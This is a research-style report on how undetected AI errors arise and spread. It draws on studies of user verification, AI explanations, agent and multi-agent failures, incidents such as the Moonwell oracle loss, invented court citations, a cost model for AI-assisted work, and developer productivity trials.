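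Participants were also poor at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists had an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had picked from the suggestions at random, they would have been right about 34% of the time, so their judgement added less than 5 percentage points.

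One participant found a test that required little medical knowledge. They appear to have deliberately held back a piece of information and then used it to check the conditions the model suggested. Tests like this can expose some mistakes, but the user still has to know which information would distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

The distance between a user's own field and the task also matters. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, to study when AI lets people do another occupation's work as quickly and as well as those who normally do it. According to Fortune (2026), the experiment involved web analysts who regularly wrote articles for the company's site, marketing specialists who did related work, and data scientists and software developers whose jobs were unrelated to writing.

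Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do* says that marketers with AI nearly matched the usual writers at developing ideas for articles. Expertise still mattered in writing the articles, and the people furthest from the field gained little. The researchers studied speed and quality, not missed errors. Still, improving an AI draft requires some of the same knowledge as checking it, because the user has to see what is wrong.

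### Whether explanations help or mislead

An AI can explain its answer to users who don't know enough to judge it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped with one kind of problem but not with another. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved working out the missing panel in a pattern. Participants got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer did not raise their average confidence, but seeing the explanation did, even though it did not make them more accurate.

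In a separate experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| Result | AI's answer only | Answer with the AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the correct answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

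People who saw explanations did better than the AI. About two-thirds of their 24-point advantage over the other group came from accepting the AI's right answers more often, and the rest from correcting more of its wrong ones. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

The results probably differed between the tasks because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. Even a reader without legal training can check each step of an explanation against the text. A written explanation of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture. Many professional questions are harder still for an outsider, because the correct answer depends on facts that appear in neither the question nor the explanation. Each LSAT group had only 20 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

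Better models do not necessarily give explanations that make their errors easier to find. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines "error verifiability" as how well an AI's justification lets a reader judge whether its answer is correct. A simple accuracy score would be misleading, because a reader who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore divided answers into four groups, by whether the answer was correct and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the justification. They then averaged the raters' accuracy with the justification across the four groups, weighting each group equally.

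Zhu and colleagues applied the measure to seven models, using other AI models as raters. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. In one smaller model, the researchers traced part of the decline to the training stage that teaches it to produce answers people prefer. Among wrong answers to school mathematics problems that raters had accepted without seeing any reasoning, showing the reasoning led raters to reject 71.7% before this stage and 60.2% after it. The researchers suggest that the training made all of the model's explanations more fluent, including the wrong ones.

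Rewriting the justifications in a different style or adding words to express the model's confidence did not help. The methods that worked added new information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or the result of an outside fact-check. Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates on competition mathematics. The students judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. That difference is too small to show harm in a group this size, but the result shows no benefit either.

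For experts, the form of the explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases and did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did about as well as those without AI.

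Spitzer and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 25–31% of the time if they saw little more than the diagnosis. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so the radiologists in that group got better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, showing the reasoning had no significant advantage.

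The evidence against lists of suggestions is stronger. Radiologists who saw such a list followed a wrong first suggestion in 63–80% of cases. The crowd workers in the experiment by Shi and colleagues also did badly when they had to choose from several candidate answers with justifications. A list with reasons can make the wrong answer look as if it has already been compared with the alternatives and found better. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) mentions a different approach, where the AI gives a case for and against each claim. This may reduce over-reliance but does not eliminate it.

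### When no expert is available

Despite these results, people without expertise may still benefit from using AI. Many have no expert to ask, and advice that is sometimes wrong may be better than their own guess. In another of the visual-puzzle experiments by Cohen and colleagues, people working alone got 24.6% right, while those who saw answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time got between 53.5% and 60.5%. People with the AI corrected few of its errors but still got more than twice as many puzzles right as those without it.

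Professionals can also benefit when they have nothing else to consult. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. The doctors could not use search engines or reference works. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who could not, but this difference was not statistically significant. The AI may therefore have misled some doctors and still improved the overall result. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system.

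The argument is weaker when people have other sources. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the control group, who could search the internet, identified relevant conditions more often than people using an LLM. Wrong advice can also be worse than none. Two participants in that experiment sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone who would otherwise have called an ambulance could die by following the second answer, and a person without medical training has no easy way to tell which answer is right.

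Non-experts can benefit from an AI system without checking its work if experts have already measured its error rate on the same task. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease, without a specialist reviewing the images. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. It would miss about one case in eight, but a clinic with no eye specialist can compare that with the share it would miss without the system. Someone who asks a general chatbot about an unusual symptom has no such figure for their question.

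## How missed errors spread through software and data systems

An error that reviewers miss can leave the document it started in and enter systems that other people and programs rely on.

### From a refund to a purchase order

A hypothetical online clothing shop receives a file of transactions from its payment company every night. Each line has an amount and a type, either "sale" or "refund". The amounts are always positive, so a $100 refund appears as 100 with the type "refund". The shop asks an AI system to write a short program that turns these files into a table of monthly net sales (sales minus refunds). Many payment files give refunds a minus sign, and the AI writes code that would be right for such a file. The code adds up all the amounts and ignores the type, so it counts every refund as a sale.

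The AI also writes tests for the code. One test uses sales of $100 and $50 and a refund of −$30, and checks that the total is $120. The code passes, and anyone who reads the test will see a refund correctly subtracted. But the refunds in the shop's real files have no minus sign.

Suppose the shop sells 1,000 jackets in a month at $100 each and refunds 150 of them. Net sales are $85,000, but the table shows $115,000. The gap is twice the value of the refunds, because the code adds money that it should subtract. If customers return a share r of what they buy, then:

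reported net sales / true net sales = (1 + r) / (1 − r)

For the jackets, r is 0.15 and the table is 35% too high. It is only 4% too high for socks with 2% returns, but 86% too high for dresses with 30% returns. A manager who happens to check the socks may therefore find nothing strange. The more often customers return a product, the more the shop will overrate it.

A forecasting program then averages the last three months of the table and predicts net sales of 1,150 jackets a month, when the true figure is 850. Analysts often test a forecast by hiding the latest month and predicting it from earlier ones. This forecast would pass that test because the hidden month contains the same error.

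The shop's buyer orders three months' worth of jackets, which comes to 3,450 instead of 2,550. At $40 each, the shop spends $36,000 on 900 jackets it doesn't need. The figures in the table, the forecast and the order all come from the same faulty step, so they match, and someone checking them may mistake that for confirmation.

| Where someone finds the error | What could expose it | What the repair involves |
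|---|---|---|
| Code, before release | A test that uses a real refund from the payment file | Changing a line or two |
| Sales table | A comparison with the money that reached the bank | Fixing the code, rebuilding every affected month and correcting reports that copied the figures |
| Forecast | A comparison with the warehouse's count of jackets sent out and returned | All of the above, plus a new forecast and a review of decisions based on the old one |
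| Purchase order | A buyer who sees that the shelves are still full | All of the above, plus cancelling the order or selling the surplus at a discount |

An error takes more work to repair at each stage because there are more copies of it to find and more people have acted on them. Repairing it can also create new errors. Suppose an analyst notices that the forecasts are always too high and, without knowing why, starts cutting them by a quarter. This brings a forecast of 1,150 down to about 860, which is close to the truth. When a programmer later fixes the conversion step, the same cut turns a correct forecast of 850 into one of about 640.

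In the three-state model, the shop's figures are contaminated and have almost no chance of recovery, because no later step uses the original transactions.

### Dependencies and tests that repeat the mistake

An error in one program can spread to any other program that uses its code or output. If the shop also calculates its tax estimate and staff bonuses from the faulty sales table, both will be wrong even if their own code is correct. The people who notice the problem may then spend days looking for a fault in the wrong program. A similar delay can occur within a single coding agent's task. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

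A test checks whether a program does what the test's author expects. If the same misunderstanding shaped both the program and the test, the test can pass even though the program is wrong. The real-world examples in *From Vibes to Outages* (Kalache, 2025), a conference talk about failures in AI-assisted coding, include AI-generated tests that mirror flawed logic.

Suppose an AI system misunderstands a file format in 5% of jobs. If someone who has read the format's documentation writes the tests, and the tests catch 90% of these mistakes, faulty code gets through in 0.5% of jobs. If the AI writes the tests from the same misunderstanding, they catch none of the mistakes, and faulty code gets through in 5% of jobs. Programmers who test their own code have always had this problem. But an AI can write 50 tests in the time a person needs to write one, and 50 passing tests look like strong evidence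 even if they all repeat the same wrong assumption.

David Loker, an executive at CodeRabbit, described a near miss to Fortune (2026). An AI assistant had written code that looked valid but was based on faulty assumptions about the system it would run on. Loker said the code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the database.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, also published a comparison of 470 open-source code changes in December 2025. It found an average of about 10.8 issues per change written with AI and 6.5 per change written by people alone. The company's own product counted the issues, which ranged from trivial to serious, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the relative number of harmful errors.

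In 2025, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks in which a known type of security flaw was possible, and found a flaw in 45% of the results. Veracode chose tasks where flaws were likely, so the 45% figure doesn't apply to AI-written code in general. The flaws are good examples of subtle errors because an insecure program can do everything its user asks and pass every test of its functions.

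### AI-assisted changes that failed in use

In February 2026, a missing conversion caused a costly failure at Moonwell, a platform where users borrow cryptocurrency by pledging other cryptocurrency as security. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a contributor and Claude Opus 4.6 co-authored a change to Moonwell's oracle, the software that supplies prices. One coin, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 ether, and an ether was worth about $1,960. The oracle should have multiplied the two to get about $2,200, but it used only the first number and priced the coin at $1.12.

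When a borrower's collateral no longer covers the loan, lending platforms let outsiders repay the debt and take the collateral. Suppose a user had borrowed $1,000 against one cbETH. At the wrong price, a trader could repay about a dollar of the loan and take a coin worth $2,200. The borrower would lose the coin, and the platform would be left with an unsecured loan of about $999. Traders took 1,096 cbETH this way, worth about $2.4 million at the intended price, and Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million in bad debt.

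The error was subtle until it went live, when Moonwell's monitoring detected the wrong price and its team restricted new borrowing. But correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and nobody could bypass them. Traders kept taking coins from existing borrowers in the meantime.

Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, which makes trading software, told critics that automated tests catch such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but that Moonwell had no test for whether a price was sensible. A rule that rejected any cbETH price far below the price of ether would have caught the error.

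The AI's share of the blame is less clear. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first attributed the error to Claude later said that even senior developers could have made it. Moonwell had also lost about $5.4 million in two earlier pricing failures within six months, which Protos attributes to market conditions and a hack elsewhere, not to AI. An error in AI-assisted code led to a large loss in this case, but the code might have been no better without AI.

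A single changed word caused a smaller outage at the coding-tool company sketch.dev in 2025. Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, explains that an LLM changed "break" to "continue" while moving code to another file. In a loop, "break" stops the repetition, while "continue" starts the next round. After the change, the program looped endlessly when it should have recorded an error and stopped, and the system crashed.

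The change was easy to miss because review software commonly shows moved code as a deletion in one file and an addition in another. A reviewer who thinks the code has only moved has little reason to compare the two versions word by word. Models did the same kind of damage to documents in DELEGATE-52, where they had to move ledger entries without altering them.

Reports about Amazon are harder to assess. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that four serious incidents had hit Amazon's retail website in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the newspaper had seen two versions of a document for an internal meeting. Only the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025.

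Amazon disputes the report. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still describes the cause as unrelated to AI, because its systems let an engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. It also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

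Other evidence does not settle the dispute. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. Amazon also doesn't identify in its statement which incident involved the wiki, so there is no good reason to blame AI for the six-hour failure.

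Even in Amazon's account, a subtle error spread. Someone left an outdated page on the wiki, an AI tool turned it into advice, and an engineer acted on it. An engineer who read the page directly might have noticed its age, but a fluent summary can remove that clue. The AI tool could have contributed to the mistake even if it was user error.

The Financial Times also reported a December 2025 interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. Amazon attributes the interruption to misconfigured access controls and denies that AI caused it. We can't reliably count the outages caused by AI from these two disputed incidents.

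### Actions that nobody can undo

Programmers often roll back a faulty change, which means restoring the previous version of the code. This prevents further damage but doesn't undo what has already happened. If the clothing shop restored an earlier conversion step, the supplier would still deliver 3,450 jackets.

Agents' errors are harder to undo because agents can send messages, move money and change accounts in the middle of a task. For example, if the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" had its memory restored to an earlier point, it would lose the false belief that Turner had received its question, but the account would keep the wrong name.

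Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover 35 of them. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the error. These figures may be too optimistic for live work, because in 92 of the runs the agent never changed anything in a shared or outside system.

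A restored agent may also repeat an action it has already completed. Payment services guard against this with an idempotency key, a unique label for each request. If a program sends the same request twice with the same key, the service pays only once. An ordinary program can resend an identical request, but an agent may rewrite it from scratch. Its first request might be "pay invoice 1042, $5,000" and its second "$5,000 to Smith Ltd for invoice 1042". If the software derives the key from the wording, the two requests get different keys and the service pays the supplier twice. Wang and colleagues cite research in which restored agents could reissue payments.

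### When agents accept a plausible wrong value

An agent's mistake may begin with a tool that gives it bad information. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how agents react when a tool call fails. Six models carried out 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as trading, travel booking and file management. In most runs, Kraishan introduced one of four faults into a single tool call. Three of the faults produced an error message, for example because the tool had timed out or was no longer available. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20–60% or a list with an item missing.

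| What the tool returned | Runs in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row suggests that 58.8% overstates how often the wrong value itself prompted a report. If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8% of runs anyway, the wrong value prompted a report in about 44% of the remaining runs (32.0 / 73.2). The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors. Many real errors are also smaller than the ones in this experiment, which should make them harder to notice. For example, a fuel reading that is 3% too high is less obviously wrong than one that exceeds the tank's capacity.

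Models that reason before they answer recovered about as often as similar models that don't. They noticed problems less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Kraishan also told two of the models to check every result, which had no measurable effect.

Kraishan's comparison of the agents' final results can miss harm from wrong values because it covers only what the agents changed in the simulated system, not what they told the user. An agent that read a wrong share price and reported it to a client would count as fully recovered. By this measure, wrong values seemed to do little harm. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs left the system in the same state as an ordinary run. Two ordinary runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance.

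The experiment used small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so current agents may catch more errors. An AI judge read what each agent wrote and decided whether the agent had treated a result as a problem. The judge agreed with a person in 86% of a sample of cases. The gap between 91% and 59% is probably too large for the judge's mistakes to explain all of it.

An agent that accepts a wrong value may pass it to other agents. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied this in more than 29,000 runs of systems where several agents share a task. Typically, one agent planned the work, another gathered evidence, a third verified it, and a fourth made the decision. The researchers deleted, delayed, altered or shortened messages between the agents. The 100 tasks included online shopping, website administration and fixing software.

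Zhou and colleagues called a failure silent if the agents carried on after the fault without any immediate rejection or stop. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, though the share depended heavily on the type of fault.

| What happened to the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content was missing | 76.2% |
| The content was changed | 26.3% |
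| An old message arrived instead | 10.0% |
| A request for work never arrived | 2.3% |
| Evidence for the decision never arrived or missed its deadline | 0% |

An agent can detect when an expected message hasn't arrived, but facts missing from a message are as easy to overlook as omissions in a clinical note.

The overall figure of 20.7% depends on the mix of faults the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how often real systems fail silently. It also includes some runs with correct answers. In one, a message lost three required pieces of evidence and the verifying agent accepted it, but the final answer was still correct. Zhou and colleagues counted this run as a failure because the task required evidence as well as an answer. That standard suits an audit or a legal opinion, but it overstates the failure rate for a user who needs only the answer.

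The study also provides direct evidence that late errors are harder to repair. In the website administration tasks, agents looked up information in several rounds. When a result went missing during these rounds, DeepSeek agents later received another table of data in 82 of 110 comparable runs, and 74 of those 82 runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When a result went missing at the final handover of evidence, no agent looked anything up again and all 110 runs failed. Similarly, the jacket order is hard to stop because nobody needs to open the payment files by that stage.

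When the agent that gathered the evidence also sent it directly to the agent making the decision, 53.0% of runs with a fault succeeded, compared with about 3% in the two designs without this second route. Part of this advantage came from the test's design, since the second route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. A second route protects a system only if it avoids the original error. For the clothing shop, a bank statement would avoid the error, but another report based on the sales table would repeat it.

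Discussion between agents is less dependable. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents answered questions over several rounds and could see one another's answers. Most of the problems were in how the group corrected mistakes and reached a decision, rather than isolated first-round errors. Many began after the agents first saw their peers' answers, and some groups suppressed a correct minority answer. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show whether discussion does more harm than good.

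The software that runs the agents can also make a crash look like a success. Wang and colleagues searched all 58 failed runs in their source collection from Magentic-One, a system that uses several agents to browse the web and handle files. They found that 26 had crashed because a content filter stopped them. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A user who saw only the answer would not know that the run had crashed.

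### Data cascades

Errors spread through data long before companies used LLMs. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for fields such as health and agriculture in India, Africa and the United States. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", their term for a series of compounding harms that starts with a problem in the data. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, usually after the system was in use.

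The 92% is a share of the practitioners interviewed, not of projects or datasets. The interviews concerned conventional machine learning, but the mechanism also applies to errors that an LLM introduces. Suppose the clothing shop uses its faulty sales table to train a model that identifies its best customers. A customer who bought $1,000 of clothes and returned $900 spent $100, but the table shows $1,900. The model rates people who return a lot as valuable, and the shop sends them discounts. They buy and return more clothes, which adds more wrong figures to the data for the next version of the model.

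By then, the shop would have to fix the conversion step and retrain the model on corrected data. It could rebuild its tables from the original files, but it could not find out what its customers would have bought without the discounts.

### Errors in trusted records

People check information less once it is in a record they trust. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce because she had not received proper notice of it. The court refused. Its order, which her husband's lawyer had apparently drafted, relied on two court decisions that did not exist.

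A lawyer's brief argues for one side, so the opponent and the judge both have a reason to question the cases it cites. When the judge signed the order, the invented cases became part of the court's official reasoning, with legal force for both parties. The woman's lawyers discovered the problem and appealed. The husband's lawyer then filed another brief, and the appeals court counted 11 bogus citations out of 15.

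In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court said the irregularities suggested the use of generative AI, but it did not establish how the false citations arose. Before the judge signed the order, anyone with access to a legal database could have exposed them in minutes. Removing them instead took an appeal, and the order would probably have stood if the woman had been unable to pay for one.

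False references have also entered the scientific record. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Expert reviewers had approved all of these papers. Because the estimate counts papers, the share of references that were invented is likely far lower than 5%. The estimate also leaves out papers with only one such reference.

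An invented reference leaves a claim without the support it appears to have, though the paper's results may still be correct. It can also spread, because researchers sometimes copy references from other papers without opening the originals. Once several papers cite an invented work, a search for its title will return results, so the work could look real in a quick check.

Peer reviewers may not be an independent check if they rely on similar tools. Naito also cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. An AI reviewer with access to a search engine could look up every reference, which few human reviewers have time to do. Without that access, it might accept an invented reference because the title and authors are plausible, which is also why another model produced it.

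People can act quickly on a published error. In 2020, in a case that didn't involve LLMs, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of a major trial because of a paper based on data that nobody could verify. The paper was retracted only after the pause.

Invented references are among the easier errors to find in a trusted record, because a search of the right database can show that the work does not exist. If an AI cites a real paper for a claim the paper does not support, the search will find the paper, and someone has to read it to catch the error. Counts of invented references therefore leave out citation errors that are harder to notice.

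## When relying on AI is worse than working without it

An AI system that makes more mistakes than a person can still be the better choice if its work costs far less. But a draft produced in a minute can cost more than it saves if its errors are expensive and nobody catches them. A fair comparison uses the total expected cost of a single task with AI and without it.

With AI, the error rate is e and the catch rate is d. A missed error costs C on average, a review costs v, and repairing an error that the reviewer catches costs r. The expected cost per task is:

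e(1 − d)C + v + e·d·r

The review cost v should also include the time a person spends writing instructions and waiting for the output. Without AI, a person does the task at a cost of w and leaves an error in a share h of the finished work, so the expected cost is:

hC + w

AI is therefore the worse choice when:

(e(1 − d) − h) × C > w − v − e·d·r

The left side is the cost of the extra errors that get through with AI, and the right side is the cost of the work AI saves. If fewer errors get through with AI than without it, and AI also saves work, the left side is negative and the right side is positive, so using AI is better however much an error costs.

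### An expert and a non-expert

Suppose an AI system makes an error in 2% of documents and a person working alone makes an error in 1%. Writing a document by hand costs $100, reviewing an AI draft costs $15, and repairing an error costs $200. These figures are invented to illustrate the formula.

An expert reviewer catches 40% of the errors, and each missed error costs $5,000. The expected cost per document is $76.60 with AI (0.02 × 0.6 × 5,000 + 15 + 0.02 × 0.4 × 200) and $150 without it (0.01 × 5,000 + 100). More errors get through with AI (1.2% against 1%), which adds $10 per document, but the work costs about $83 less.

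A non-expert catches only 10% of the errors. A missed error costs $20,000 because other people have already acted on it by the time it is found. The expected cost is now $375.40 with AI and $300 without it, because AI saves about $85 of work but adds $160 in expected costs from errors.

The two cases differ in both the catch rate and the cost of an error. The table separates their effects.

| | Missed error costs $5,000 | Missed error costs $20,000 |
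|---|---|---|
| Expert with AI (catches 40%) | $76.60 | $256.60 |
| Non-expert with AI (catches 10%) | $105.40 | $375.40 |
| Without AI | $150 | $300 |

In this example, AI is the worse choice only when the reviewer misses enough errors and those errors are expensive enough. The expert does worse with AI only if a missed error costs more than $41,700, while the threshold for the non-expert is $10,575. If each missed error costs $20,000, the reviewer has to catch at least 29% of errors for AI to break even.

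The non-expert's loss also depends on having a good alternative. Someone who can't recognise a wrong document probably gets more than 1% of their own documents wrong, and AI is cheaper if their unaided error rate exceeds about 1.4%. A 1% error rate is more realistic for a professional the non-expert might hire instead, but AI would still be cheaper if the professional charged more than about $175. The people most likely to lose by using AI are therefore those who can't check its work but could get the task done well and cheaply without it.

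### Rare large losses and reused results

The cost C is an average, and a few very large losses can account for most of it. Suppose 99 in 100 missed errors cost the expert's firm $5,000 each and the remaining one costs $5 million. The average rises to $54,950, which is above the expert's limit. The expected cost per document becomes $676 with AI and about $650 without it, so using AI is slightly worse.

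The firm would have trouble noticing this. With AI, about one document in 8,300 leads to a $5 million loss, so there is an 89% chance that the first 1,000 documents cause no such loss. If they don't, AI would appear to save about $73 per document. An average also understates the danger if a single such loss would bankrupt the firm.

People make catastrophic mistakes too, and the formula multiplies h by the same C. Large losses are a reason to avoid AI only if more errors go uncaught with it, or if its errors are more serious than a person's. If the expert caught 60% of the errors instead of 40%, 0.8% of documents would be wrong with AI and 1% without it, and the possibility of a $5 million loss would be a reason to use AI.

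Reuse raises the cost of an error in a similar way. If each use of a wrong document costs $5,000, AI is cheaper for the expert when people use every document eight times ($496.60 with AI against $500 without it), but not when they use it nine times ($556.60 against $550). The review costs the same however often people use the document, so more careful checking pays off quickly. If the expert spent three times as much on each review and caught 60% of the errors, the cost with nine uses would fall to about $407.

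This makes it hard to say whether AI is good or bad for a whole profession. A lawyer using the same model might save money on a one-off letter but lose money on a contract template that colleagues copy for years.

### What the meta-analyses compare

In the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI that do not generate text. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

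People with AI still did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. The negative result arises because, in many experiments, the AI would have done even better without the person.

The same researchers reported a successor in October 2026. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern was the same:

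| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 standard deviations moves an average person to about the 70th percentile of people working without AI. The 2026 analysis's figure in the second row of the table is less certain, because only 171 of its 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone. Excluding outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20.

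In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and personally checked only 30 papers at each stage. A model from a different company found no wrong figures in another sample of 30 papers. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, so the true gain may be smaller than reported.

On average, therefore, the experiments suggest that people do better with AI than alone. But these averages combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, and don't weight errors by how serious they are. A tool could raise the average score and still let through more of the rare mistakes that account for most of C.

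### Experienced developers working on their own code

The best-known evidence that AI can slow experts down is METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which of them could be done with AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

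In one study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The loss came from the time spent on v and r. Missed errors do not explain it, because the finished code was of similar quality with or without AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Suppose each suggestion were a whole task that the developer had to do by hand after rejecting it. With 56% of suggestions rejected, AI would save time only if instructing it and checking its output took less than 44% as long as doing the task by hand. The developers were already fast because they knew their projects well, and AI slowed them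 down more on the tasks they knew best.

These results come from early-2025 tools and an unusual group of programmers. Becker and colleagues expected that AI might speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect on speed.

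The true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, but thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before.

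*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated a 6% speedup from AI overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore have some idea of where AI helps most, even if they misjudge how much it helps.

Time on a fixed task is also an incomplete measure. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, because people may use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon but would never have built it by hand, it would be misleading to count all the time the manual work would have taken as a saving. The survey relies on people's own estimates, though, and the developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI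 had made them faster.

### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment, which lets the other side win without a trial. The court is still supposed to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt cases that the Superior Court of Los Angeles had approved. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before a judgment. Court staff have about four minutes per case, and a case file averages 55 pages.

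The researchers built an assistant that checks each case against seven requirements, such as whether the company suing has proved the date of the last payment. The model, GPT-4.1, first picks out relevant quotations and tables. Ordinary software then looks for them in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model writes a recommendation only after this check, with links to the pages it relied on.

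In a controlled experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Those who used it spent 25.9% less time on each requirement and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate. Averaged over the seven requirements, the error rate was about 12% without the assistant and about 6% with it, so in the formula, e(1 − d) was below h. The work was also faster, so if the errors were equally serious in both groups, using AI was the better choice however harmful an error is.

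The study provides less evidence on that last condition. Only 11 of each group's 204 reviews involved a case that the court should have rejected outright. Students rejected 8 of these without the assistant and 9 with it. The difference was clearer in each group's 18 reviews where the award should have been smaller. Students caught 11 of these without the assistant and 17 with it.

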